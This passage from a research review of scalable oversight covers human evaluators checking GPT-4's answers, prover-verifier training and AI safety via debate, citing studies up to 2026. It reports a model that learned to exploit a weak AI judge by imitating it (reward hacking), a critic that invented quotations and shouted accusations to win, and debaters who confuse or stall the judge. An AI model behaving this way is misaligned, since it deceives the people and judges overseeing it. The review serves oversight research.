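Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied a more ordinary situation, in which the model is usually right and its evaluators know this. They recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants said how likely each answer was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

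Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers would have done as well as people who did 16 hours of research.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Many seem to have taken the lack of contrary evidence as support, as some people in Aslett and colleagues' search experiments may have done. One GPT-4 participant wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This inference would be reasonable if the research had been likely to uncover a mistake, but experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. The research was still of some use, since participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when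 it was right.

An earlier experiment by the same team also found no clear benefit. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it before answering scored 69%, and people who also saw a short argument for each answer scored 73%. These models are old and the help was simple, so the results are weak evidence about longer debates.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and others, in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia's team suspects that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can raise scores even if people catch no mistakes in the answers they accept. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70% on average. If a model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question,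 the two together score 40% + 0.75 × 60% = 85%. On the questions the person doesn't know, they score 75%, the same as the model alone.

The evidence for this is that, on a test of factual knowledge, participants exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. But harder questions might produce the same pattern, since people may talk longer when they are stuck. A test of oversight should therefore include questions that the evaluators cannot answer, and compare their score with what they would get by accepting everything.

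### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. In prover-verifier training, a strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is right. Training rewards the prover in one role for correct solutions that the verifier rates as right, and in another role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as right. The verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, and the process repeats. Over time, the prover should learn to write correct solutions that are hard to confuse with wrong ones.

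The verifier should accept the prover's solution whenever the answer is right (completeness) and reject every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it (soundness).

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes the method's main drawback, a loss of accuracy. When Kirchner and colleagues applied the method to school mathematics in 2024, their model got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They call this loss the legibility tax.

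Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their test, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right and its translated solutions 56.9%, while a prover trained in the older way got 22.3%.

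They did not test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily. The solutions became shorter and more structured, but wrong solutions can also be short and structured. The models were also small and old. The solver's mistakes remain in the translation, where the hope is that a verifier will catch more of them.

Soundness is also hard to establish, because it must hold for every possible wrong solution and training covers only the tricks that the prover happens to find. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise distinguishes a guarantee against every strategy from a low average error. It also notes that much of this research assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, though hurried or inexpert people often do.

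Without such training, better models do not necessarily write reasoning that is easier to check. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg (2026) gave weaker models parts of the reasoning written by 12 stronger models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the task. Reasoning from the highest-performing models helped least.

### Can a skilled debater win by manner?

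The main objection to debate is that a skilled debater can win without being right, which Levy and Grundmann also argued against Goldman. A model trained to win might therefore learn to be persuasive instead of accurate. Defenders of debate reply that the opponent is just as skilled and can show the judge the flaw in a misleading argument.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much presentation affects human judges. Their 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Speaking order had a larger effect, with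 63% of participants identifying the culprit when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

This confirms the worry but does not test the reply, because the opponent's speeches stayed the same when the researchers added a trick, so the opponent never had a chance to expose it. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick may be weaker than the ones they tested. Some results suggest that exposing tricks would help. Participants who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. However, more careful readers may simply have been better at spotting tricks, using evidence and reaching the right verdict.

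In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions, so the model could adapt to the judge. Without a critic, it learned to exploit the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

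In another version, a critic was trained alongside the model and earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed close to its peak as training continued. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The steadier accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

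The critic also learned tricks. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. They also tested a judge that could not reason before its verdict or write more than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic invented quotations and put its accusations in capital letters, and the judge often believed it.

Letting the first model answer the critic undid much of the damage with the weakened judge, but made no difference with the ordinary one. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not been trained to win. Rebuttals may be most useful when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge cannot detect the bluffing.

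An equally skilled opponent is therefore not enough if the judge cannot tell a true objection from a false one. It also doesn't help if the opponent makes the same mistake as the proposer, a particular risk when both are copies of one model. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic endorsed a wrong answer 7% to 20% of the time. A losing debater may also try to prevent a decision. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) use a simple mathematical model to show that debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall.

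A harder problem arises when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) analyse such obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong, but finding it would take either debater far too long. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but can only guess which step to attack. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge will check that step and find nothing wrong, so the dishonest debater can win without knowing where the error is.

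They propose that the honest debater give probabilities instead of choosing a step. In this example, it could say that each step is 99% likely to be right but that one of them must be wrong, so the chance that all 100 are right is zero. The dishonest debater would then have to show that these probabilities are wrong, which is hard without knowing where the error is. The remedy is theoretical, and it still requires the honest debater to estimate the probabilities well.
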